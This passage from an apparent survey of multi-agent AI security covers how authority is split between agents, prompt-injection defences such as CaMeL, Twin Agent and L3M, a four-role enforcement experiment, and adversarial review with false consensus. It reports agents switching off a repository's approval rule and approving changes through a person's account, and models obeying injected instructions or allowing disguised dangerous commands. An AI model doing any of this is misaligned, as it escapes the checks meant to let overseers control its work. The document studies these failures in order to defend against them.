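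Adding an agent can affect these numbers in two ways. Under authority separation, the new agent becomes necessary, so the smallest group grows and the original agent's score falls. This happens in Gemini's Yolo mode, where model review lowers the assistant's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468. Under authority replication, the new agent can bring about the same outcome alone, and the original agent's score does not fall.

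Helpers usually copy the main assistant's authority. An eligible helper in Codex inherits the main assistant's permissions and scores the same 0.764 in the approval modes, and the main assistant's score does not change however many helpers it starts. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for searching code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. Its Generalist matches the main assistant wherever the command line is available, its Investigator can do little more than read (0.115 without model review), and its CLI Help agent can bring about none of the 599 outcomes.

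This is why Principal Authority scores don't add up to a fixed total. The Shapley value, a standard index from game theory, divides one unit of power among the players. It gives each player 1/2 both when executors A and B can each change an account number alone and when executor A needs reviewer R to change it. Principal Authority also gives 1/2 each in the second case, but in the first it gives each executor 1, because A can use the password just as well when B has it too.

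Developers often want replication because ten helpers search faster than one and a spare executor can take over when the first one fails. But each additional agent that holds the password is another one that a planted sentence can mislead, and copying the password adds no checks. The enforced supplier team could add a second executor without lowering *m*, since that executor would also need the other four principals. In the version that relies on prompts, the second executor would be another agent able to change any account number alone.

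*L3M* (2026) describes a harness built around separation from the start. An agent can grant permissions to agents it has started but never to itself. In one pattern, an agent builds a program that it can't run, and a second agent receives that exact program and runs it without being able to change it. L3M provides the parts for this pattern but doesn't require developers to use them.

### When agents sign for one another

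This counting assumes that two signatures come from two parties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) repeats a security industry warning that agents may break this assumption by routing approvals through each other, so that separation becomes self-approval. If the harness accepts an approval from any agent with "reviewer" in its title, and the maker can start such an agent, then the maker writes both the script and the instructions for judging it. AuthorityLens would still count two principals, because it treats each newly started agent as a new principal and every reviewer as separate, whether or not the reviewer is independent.

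Jing's tests pessimistically assume that whenever the control software calls for a human decision, the action goes ahead, as if the agent had granted its own request. The headline results count these actions as carried out. Jing did not test agents that collude.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure with stricter conditions, called the authority cut. It is the smallest number of signers an attacker must take over to get a valid approval for a false claim. The authority cut is one when a single signature is enough and two when the rule requires any two of three designated signers. Several signatures from one principal count once. The measure is valid only if each signer controls its own credential and the honest signers refuse to sign unsupported claims. If the maker can use the reviewer's key, a two-signature rule protects no better than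 a one-signature rule.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how models responded to such approvals. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the protected action on a false claim when the attacker controlled too few signers to approve it. It did so in 40 per cent of cases when the attacker controlled the only signer, and in 33 per cent when the attacker controlled both signers under a two-signature rule. By contrast, Nvidia's Nemotron requested the action in 40 to 50 per cent of cases in several conditions where no valid approval could exist. The number of signers limits which approvals an attacker can produce, but it doesn't stop a model from requesting the action without a valid approval.

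Two signatures can mean little in practice when agents work through their users' accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the development of credit-analysis software at Bashi AI, a small London company where Manji is the technical lead. The company stored its code on GitHub and required an account other than the author's to approve every change to the main version. Agents prepared most of the changes, and they used their users' accounts because they had none of their own. Over two weeks in October 2026, 263 changes went in with a valid approval. For 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

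Over a slightly longer period, Manji's account approved 86 changes, and agents submitted all of the approvals. Some conveyed Manji's own decision. He left others to agents instructed to review adversarially, and neither he nor GitHub recorded which were which. The approving agent was not the one that had prepared the change, so calling them all self-approvals would be an overstatement. But his colleagues also used agents, so a change could be drafted and approved without any person deciding on it, even though the record showed two people.

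Manji's account could also change the approval rule, and at the end of September agents switched off enforcement for individual changes. Requiring two approvals gives very little protection if one approver can suspend the requirement. His recommendations include recording who made a decision separately from whose account was used to carry it out, and denying agents' credentials access to the controls that govern them.

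According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when its agent Copilot writes a change and asks a user to review it, that user's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else must approve. But in 2026 GitHub introduced a setting that lets an AI reviewer's approval count, as announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. AI review of AI work is already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 agent-written changes that had received an AI review, and in 208,145 of them the same product had written and reviewed the code. Most of the agent-written changes they identified had no detectable AI review, and a review is not always a binding approval. Two copies of one product can hold separate credentials and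 still make the same mistakes, and counting approvals won't reveal this.

### What the measure leaves out

A reviewer that approves everything raises *m* as much as one that reads every line. Codex's two approval modes have the same figures in the table, but a user and a Guardian agent would probably refuse different requests.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested the reviewing agent that OpenAI built for Codex. The reviewer approved about 99 per cent of real requests to act outside Codex's restricted working area, and refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which the main agent went too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

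People in the same position may do much worse. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, yet AuthorityLens would give both reviewers the same credit. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The gap between testers and classifier may be smaller in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product.

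Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents to them, but 3 per cent of individual permission requests. In the supplier example, the finance manager's approval is therefore probably a better check when it covers one readable plan than when it covers a long series of commands.

*m* also counts how many principals must take part, which can be many more than the number that must go wrong. Changing an account number takes five principals in the enforced team. But if a forged letter deceives the planner, the thief gets paid even if the other four do their jobs properly, because the script will match both the plan and the letter.

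The results for the coding agents also depend on the list. Chen and colleagues give reading a file the same weight as deploying software, and they measure what is possible rather than how likely or harmful it is. If they missed a route to an outcome they counted as possible, that outcome may need fewer principals than they report, but not more.

The best evidence for the first premise is Gemini's default mode with model review, which let a single principal act alone on only 11 of 552 outcomes without removing any outcomes. Authority over nearly everything a coding agent does can therefore be divided. Adding agents doesn't divide it automatically. In OpenCode, the main agent and each helper could bring about all 537 outcomes alone. In the supplier example, the premise holds for changing an account number only if the executor can't run an unapproved script and no agent can supply another's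 approval.

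## Enforcing limits outside the model

AuthorityLens counts how many participants an outcome needs, assuming the system's rules hold. Whether they hold depends largely on where they are enforced. In the supplier example, either the executor's prompt or the database could enforce the order of approvals, and the difference matters once the executor misreads its instructions or is misled by a letter.

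### Rules in prompts and rules in software

Jing tested how well a rule in a prompt works when nothing outside the model enforces it. Three models, claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra, received the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. They then judged 150 proposed actions, five times each. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of the disguised dangerous commands. One model accepted the words "please execute this" as sufficient approval. Even at the setting that should make the models' output most repeatable, five judgements of the same action agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time.

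These figures probably overstate the problem, because they also follow Jing's rule of counting a request for approval as a yes, even though the prompt told the models to request approval. An attentive reviewer would have stopped some of those actions. Still, the most permissive model chose to execute the action without requesting approval in 67.3 per cent of its calls, although only 30 of the 150 actions were routine.

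Security engineers try to rest a system's protection on a small part, called the trusted computing base, that an attacker cannot influence and that behaves the same way every time. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that when a model decides whether an action is allowed, it becomes part of that base, even though its behaviour is probabilistic. If a model refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can keep searching for the 1 per cent it allows, and nobody can prove that the model will always apply a policy. A database permission may be set wrongly or contain a bug, but it does not allow or refuse requests by chance.

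### Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of its context and treat the rest only as material.

Training does a good deal to protect models against prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models with no defence beyond the models' own training. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can adapt to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity.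 Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in outside text, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, discovers that it depends on another issue, and sensibly decides to summarise both. In both cases, outside text changes what the agent does in a way the user wants. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but these may not be clear from the text itself.

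### One email request, two models

A model that reads untrusted text may obey instructions in it, so a developer can withhold tools from that model. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. The privileged model has the tools and reads only what the user writes. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, stores the untrusted text under labels and shows the privileged model only the labels.

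Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and reports only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to find Bob's address in $VAR1. The controller fills in the text of the email and passes the question on.
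4. The quarantined model returns an address, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model orders a reminder to $VAR2. The controller substitutes the address and sends the message.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox. This may completely fool the quarantined model, which Willison's design assumes could "go rogue at any moment". But that model cannot delete anything, and the controller treats its output as text. The privileged model could delete the inbox but never receives the instruction.

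This protection disappears if any of the quarantined model's free text reaches the privileged model. Willison made an exception only for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and because a hijacked model can still write something that tricks the user.

Step 4 also has a gap. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence the address the quarantined model returns, so that the reminder goes to a stranger. If the user had asked to send Bob a confidential document, the same substitution would leak it.

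Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this gap and built CaMeL (2025) to close it. In Willison's explanation, which uses the same request, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before the email is opened. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it inherits the email's untrusted tag. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the policy might let the assistant email a known address without asking but require it to ask the user about an unfamiliar one.

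The interpreter is ordinary code, so it applies the policy in the same way whatever the email contains. Someone still has to write and update the policy, and if it requires confirmation too often, users will get used to clicking yes. Good policies for agents are hard to write because the right permissions change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 and then asks for a summary of it. The comment requires writing to one text box, and the summary requires reading a page. By the time the user asks for the summary, the agent's context may already contain untrusted text, which makes it a poor basis for working out the new permissions.

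In the supplier example, this kind of checking could not pick out the thief's account number. All 300 new numbers come from letters, so all 300 carry the untrusted tag. A policy could only block every number or ask the finance manager about each one. The tags would at least show that the numbers need to be confirmed from a source other than the letters.

### What the split costs, and how Twin Agent loosens it

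CaMeL has to settle its plan before reading the documents. This works for sending a reminder but works badly for repairing software, where each discovery changes what to do next.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. An unprotected agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9 per cent of the tasks, and 41.5 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9 per cent of the tasks. Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of retries to save computing time, and they put CaMeL's originally reported score at about 35 per cent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or add to the prompt.

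CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. On a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is probably because the privileged model has to write a program for data it has not seen, and stronger models do this better. The tool descriptions also had to state the exact format of each tool's results, since the model couldn't look at a result and adjust.

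A system can also recover some flexibility by letting a little information cross from the quarantined side, in a form too restricted to carry an instruction. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) limits this information to numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. *L3M* describes an agent that sorts bug reports without opening them. A fresh helper with no permissions reads each report and answers a single question, such as whether it describes a fault in a particular component. Ordinary code turns any reply other than "yes" or "no" into "unclear". With three possible answers, a report can pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence to the agent that acts, though the answer may still be wrong.

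Twin Agent, published in July 2026, allows only short hints to pass from an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted material, to a Safe Agent, which acts without seeing that material. The Explore Agent cannot take privileged actions. At each step, it looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in the AgentDojo tests. The hint can be short because the Safe Agent already has most of the context and needs only what will help with its next action, not a summary of a whole bug report. The software enforces the length limit, and a detector, itself a prompted model, is meant to block suspicious hints.

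| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed, % | Attacks that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2 | 97.0 |
| | Strict split, no hints | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |

The strict split scored zero on software repair because the agent that could change the code had no information about what was wrong with it. Twin Agent matched the undefended agents' task scores overall, but success on AgentDojo's messaging tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent.

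Hu and colleagues then built a stronger attack designed with knowledge of Twin Agent. In single-step tests, it took control of the Explore Agent every time. Over full repair tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and in 11 cases (4.7 per cent of the 232) the Safe Agent eventually carried out the harmful action. When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. Luck therefore played a part, but an attacker can try more than once.

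Software stops the Explore Agent from acting and cuts off long hints. Twin Agent otherwise relies on the detector and on the Safe Agent resisting short injections, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the Safe Agent will resist them. Longer hints improved the repairs but also gave an attacker more room for an injection. With hints limited to 50 or 100 characters, the system cost roughly twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

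### When to take a tool away, and what an approval should cover

A single agent can get some of the same protection by losing its tools before it reads anything dangerous. Dongol worked out when this is enough, with computer-checked proofs.

He judges an agent's security by comparing it with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can tell apart two values of the user's private data by injecting text, some message would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent. This standard allows disclosures the user wanted. If Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing new, but an instruction to include a password reset code gains information the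 reference agent would never send.

Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if software withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call by the time the first untrusted text arrives, and never restores them. The proof covers agents with a fixed plan and injections that each cause a single call, and assumes the attacker sees the messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough, because an agent that loses its email tool after reading an untrusted message, but before opening a secret file, could already have sent any private data in its memory.

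The drawback is that an agent that has lost its email tool can't reply to the email. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses everything would also count as secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

An approval can let the agent use a tool after reading untrusted text, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. If Alice approves the next email whatever it contains, an injected call can use that approval to send private data, leaving none for her own reply. If she approves an exact recipient and text, only the message she read can go out. Under Dongol's standard, the exact approval is secure and the general one is not, though an attacker who can time the messages may learn something even from the exact one.

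### A four-role experiment

In September 2026, Jing ran the fullest test of enforced roles by placing four roles between an agent and the operating system. A planner drafts actions. A policy gate, a program with 17 rules, allows each action, refuses it or asks a person. An executor holds the privileges and runs only what the gate has cleared. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing assumes the agent proposing the actions is the attacker, either because somebody has hijacked it or because it is pursuing a harmful goal of its own.

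The planner can submit an action as a structured form, with a named operation and full file paths, so the gate does not have to interpret a command. An approval applies to the exact bytes of the file that will run. The executor checks those bytes again just before running the file and marks the approval as used.

The benchmark had 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing policy file. Jing fixed the cases before testing and ran them on eight versions of the system, five of which can be compared directly. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could run.

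| Version | Attacks that succeeded, % | Normal tasks refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no controls | 98.3 | 0 |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6 | 0 |
| Full four-role design | 30.8 | 0 |
| The same, with a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 30.8 | 0 |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7 | 11.1 |

With the byte check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of altered actions and misused approvals, up from 61.3 per cent, but the check made no difference to disguised commands. The sandbox, which restricts the files and devices a program can reach, accounted for the entire fall from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent. A rule that looks for a forbidden path can miss an unusual way of writing it, whereas the sandbox acts on the file the command finally reaches.

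The sandbox also caused all the refusals of normal work, initially 11 of 54 tasks (20.4 per cent). Jing found that five of these tasks only read files, and that his simulation had wrongly treated them as attempts to write. The other six were refused mostly because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not. Matching the two lists of allowed folders more closely might prevent some of these refusals.

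The deployed version also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The rate would be lower if a person refused requests for approval.

Jing found four defects in his own software, all of them by running tests and none by reviewing the design:

- A programming mistake crashed part of the gate, and the system treated each crash as a refusal. It looked strict when in fact a feature was broken.
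- The log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, 9.66 per cent of them with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Locking the file stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.
- Approvals originally covered the description of an action and not the file itself. In live tests, two of seven files altered after approval deleted a decoy. After the repair, none of the seven ran.
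- An approval could be used again. The system blocked 77.8 per cent of such attempts, and all of them once Jing made approvals single-use.

The last two would have let an agent bypass the separation of roles entirely, and a diagram of the four roles would not have shown them. Enforcing limits in software avoids the model's unpredictability but introduces ordinary bugs.

The 7.7 per cent figure needs some caution because one researcher, Jing, built the system, the benchmark and a simulation of the sandbox, and ran everything on one Windows computer. He later ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since these were not the five commands the simulation had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive, where the sandbox did not restrict deletion. The real sandbox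 still made a large difference. When Jing switched it off, 45 of 88 commands that it had refused or made harmless went through, and none changed in the other direction.

Jing also started with prewritten actions, so the main benchmark does not measure how often a working agent would propose them. His results do not cover colluding agents or an agent that persuades the person answering the gate's questions.

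### Giving writing and running to different holders

In Jing's design, the executor refuses files that have changed. *L3M*, published by a group at Amazon in October 2026, goes further and gives the agent that writes a program no means of running it. It assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the model and chooses its next actions. When an agent starts, the harness gives it permission tokens that name particular folders, code branches or websites. Every tool that interacts with the outside world requires the right token, and the harness does not offer an agent any such tool without it.

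The agent that builds a program first downloads the necessary components, with network access but without access to the private source code. It then compiles the source without network access. An attacker who hijacks this agent can produce a harmful program, but one that nobody has run yet. The agent that runs the program receives it by its hash and can write only to a new, empty folder, so an attacker who hijacks this second agent can't change the program.

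The handover remains a weak point because the runner will run a harmful program if whoever passes it on doesn't check it first. Compiling can also execute code, so the builder needs its own sandbox. *L3M* acknowledges that a hijacked agent can still do anything its permissions allow, and that a person removes the protection by giving one agent both the private source and open network access.

The limits also reduce the agent's performance. On 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, the *L3M* harness scored 41.7 per cent when the agent had a general command line and no review, and 27.0 per cent when the agent had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had bounded in advance. Claude Code with its permission checks off scored 59.5 per cent, although part of that gap arose because nobody had yet tuned the *L3M* harness.

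### Separate agents or separate permissions

In Jing's experiment, the reductions in attack success came from a rule-based program and a sandbox, neither of which is a language model. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for both the privileged and quarantined roles in their tests of CaMeL. The protection in these designs comes from limits on what each part can do and read, not from adding a second model.

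Adding agents can weaken this kind of enforcement. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each running CaMeL correctly on its own. An orchestrator received untrusted text as data, then included it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related class of attack, the confused deputy, in which an agent with few permissions gets a more privileged one to act for it. Both groups' remedy is software that tracks information as it passes between agents. In Peters-Gill's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never when the interpreter also kept instructions and data apart in messages between agents. The strongest models gained little because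 they resisted nearly all of these attacks even without CaMeL.

Separate agents are still useful for controlling information. A harness can revoke an agent's password at any moment, but text the agent has read stays in its context. An agent that reads suspicious documents must therefore lose its tools. If the task also requires acting on those documents, a second agent can do the reading, and the first can keep its tools as long as software controls what the second can send back.

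The evidence supports the second premise for limits that software enforces on every route to the harmful outcome, but gives little reason to trust a limit that exists only in a prompt. Even the enforced limits in Jing's system let through 7.7 per cent of the disguised commands, so the premise holds only to a degree, and only as far as someone has tested the software. These limits also don't prevent harmful actions that the permissions allow, such as entering the thief's account number.

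## Adversarial review: how it works and when it helps

The enforced limits let the thief's account number through, so stopping it requires correction. An agent or person has to notice that the number is wrong, and their objection has to change what happens next. For the first step, developers often use a reviewing agent instructed to look for faults.

### What makes a review adversarial

An adversarial reviewer is told to find reasons to reject the work, rather than asked for an opinion on it as an ordinary reviewer would be. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared two instructions of roughly this kind on manuscripts with 145 known errors. Two older models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for a review and 22.2 per cent when told to verify the contents, so they missed more than three quarters even with the firmer instruction.

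In self-critique, an agent criticises its own work. In debate, two agents argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. An adversarial reviewer only has to list faults, not beat an opponent, and somebody then has to check those faults against the work.

Developers also use "debate" for a looser arrangement in which several agents read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) with teams of ten identical small models. The teams used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that each revised their answers alone, and were no more accurate. In the worst setting, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. The models were far weaker than current ones and had no assigned roles.

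A test differs from all of these because it runs the work and compares the result with the expected one. Wahi ran a system in which one model rewrote another's instructions and a third graded each rewrite before the system tried it. Automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 rewrites. Six of those had passed the grader and then lowered measured performance, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

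A test is worth running wherever one exists. In the supplier example, running the script on a copy of the database and counting the changed records would reveal the missing condition more reliably than any reader could. But this test wouldn't reveal that the account number was the thief's, because nobody can write down the expected result without already knowing the right number. Review is mainly useful for faults of this second kind.

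### The Adversarial Review protocol

A reviewer can be wrong too, and a maker that acts on a mistaken complaint may spoil good work. The three-agent protocol in *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic whose job is to challenge the review.

1. The maker produces a version of the work, which may be code or a plan, and a log of what it changed since the last version.
2. The work is now frozen. The reviewer reads it, lists any faults and ends with a verdict, either approving it or asking for changes.
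3. A newly started critic reads the work and the review. It answers two questions: is each reported fault real, and did the reviewer miss any? It ends by agreeing or disagreeing.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review and the critic judges again. This continues until they agree or have used five rounds.
5. If the reviewer found no faults in its first review and the critic agreed immediately, the process stops. Otherwise the maker edits the work and the new version goes back to step 2.

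Steps 2 to 4 form an inner loop in which only the text of the review changes. The maker edits the work in the outer loop, after the reviewer and critic have settled what they think is wrong. This keeps the maker from "fixing" something before anyone has checked the complaint. The stopping rule is strict. If the reviewer and critic approve the work only after an argument, it goes through another round, and approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

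Qiu and Gill first tested the protocol on 105 programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They compared it with simpler arrangements and with MARS, an earlier design in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved, % | Hard problems solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77 | 35 |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77 | 35 |
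| One reviewer | 2 | 77 | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75 | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82 | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87 | 43 |

(The paper's text also gives 85 per cent for MARS, but 82 fits the five-point gap that it reports.)

A single reviewer made almost no difference. Qiu and Gill suggest it may approve everything without checking, or raise many small complaints and miss the real problem. The gain from 77 to 87 per cent is about ten problems, and the lead over MARS is about five. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than the critic, because Adversarial Review let the maker edit its code repeatedly, while the maker edited only once with one or two reviewers. Extra attempts alone can solve more problems.

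The second test, SWE-bench Verified, was closer to ordinary programming work. It contains 500 real bugs from public software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether each fix works. The coding agent solved 71.6 per cent without review, 72.6 per cent with MARS and 75.2 per cent with Adversarial Review. With Adversarial Review, the agent fixed 18 more bugs than without review and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

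In this test, no program enforced the protocol, including its strict stopping rule. The agent received the protocol as a written document and decided for itself when to call the reviewer and the critic. The document also limited each stage to two outer rounds, after which the agent moved on even if the reviewer still objected.

Two of the repairs show how the same exchange can help or harm. In the first, clearing a chart erased the settings that kept some of its labels hidden. The unreviewed agent and MARS both wrote code to restore the settings afterward, and both repairs failed. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected and the maker removed the cause instead. The maker's patch was less than half as long and passed.

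The second request was to add one option for table headers. Without review, the agent wrote 24 lines that worked. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as irrelevant. Although the maker was prompted to fix only the issue described, it then added a new function and removed a setting that other code relied on, and its code failed the tests.

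### False consensus

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviews themselves, on 100 real code changes that human reviewers had already commented on. A language model matched the agents' comments to the human ones. The score, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of the agents' comments that match a human one) with recall *R* (the share of the human comments that the agents found):

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

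Adversarial Review scored 0.457, the lowest of the four methods. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503. Adding a critic made the reviews worse, and two cases suggest why.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three doubtful concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The scoring model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

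In the other, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a concern about a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, reported it.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, or agreement without enough evidence. The protocol had asked the agents to agree, which was easier than finding out who was right. Anyone who read only the final verdict would mistake their agreement for two separate checks.

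Qiu and Gill changed only the prompts. The critic now had to agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted the reviewer, or disagree without such a citation. In the last case, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the fault, and could no longer dismiss the concern as speculative. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any method. However, they measured the rise on the same 100 changes that had exposed the problem, so it may be smaller on new ones. The measure also penalises reporting a genuine fault that no human reviewer mentioned. The SWE-bench result comes from the original prompts, so nobody knows how much the evidence rule would add there.

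*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two causes of false consensus. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake separately, or they may move towards what the others appear to think.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) isolated the second cause. In 480 cases from fields such as hiring and financial compliance, four agents each decided alone whether to proceed with, block or refer the case. They then decided again after reading comments written by the researchers, which hinted at a group opinion that didn't exist and stated no vote. Accuracy fell in all nine models, for example from 77.6 to 61.2 per cent in Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0 to 29.2 per cent in a small Qwen model.

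Showing each agent what the others had decided alone reversed much of the damage. Among agents that had abandoned a correct decision, 94.6 per cent of those running Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to it, compared with only 62.3 per cent for a small Llama model. This suggests a simple precaution in which the harness records each reviewer's verdict before that reviewer reads anyone else's. In Adversarial Review, the critic reads the review before committing to an opinion of the work, so it has no earlier verdict to return to.

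### From an objection to a changed result

Even a correct objection may have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. One team was a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

In the pipeline, 86.1 per cent of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4 per cent in the discussion group. But a useful criticism changed the pipeline's next answer only 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent in the group. The pipeline solved 85.2 per cent of the problems and the group solved 89.2 per cent. A single agent that could retry after failures solved 78.8 per cent with about an eighth of the pipeline's tokens. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, where the teams gained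 roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 2 on the easiest.

Telling the executor to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy, but putting the advice directly into its working context helped somewhat. The two teams differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that ignored criticism caused the gap. It does show that a reviewer's quality is a poor predictor of what the team does with its findings.

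Accepting every objection doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model, the maker, solve 100 olympiad problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. The maker revised its answer once after a rejection.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, % | Correct answers rejected, % | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Final score |
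|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model as the maker | 85 | 35 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| Mid-sized model from another developer | 56 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Weak model | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors, but its gain of six points was not statistically significant. It also wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The maker kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all to wrong answers. If the maker had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the final score would have fallen below 52. The weak reviewer changed nothing and doubled the number of tokens used. This was a pilot with one maker, and 100 problems are too few to show that the mid-sized reviewer really beat the same-model one on the final score.

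Models often fail to correct the errors they find. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when an agent correctly flagged content as wrong, its replacement was also wrong in 53 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

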